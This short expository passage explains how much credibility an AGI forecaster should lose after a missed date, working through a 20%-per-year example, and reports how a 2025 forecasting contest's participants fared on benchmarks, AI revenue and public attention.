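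How much credibility a missed date should cost depends on what the forecaster said. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next three years. The chance that it doesn't arrive in any of them is

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51,$$

so three years without AGI are about what this person expected. Someone who was 95% sure of AGI by the end of those years deserves much less trust afterwards. The people who took part in the 2025 forecasting contest expected human-level AI early, and AI Futures Project reports that they were about right on benchmarks that year and too low on AI companies' revenue. They did overestimate one thing, which was how much attention the public would pay to AI.
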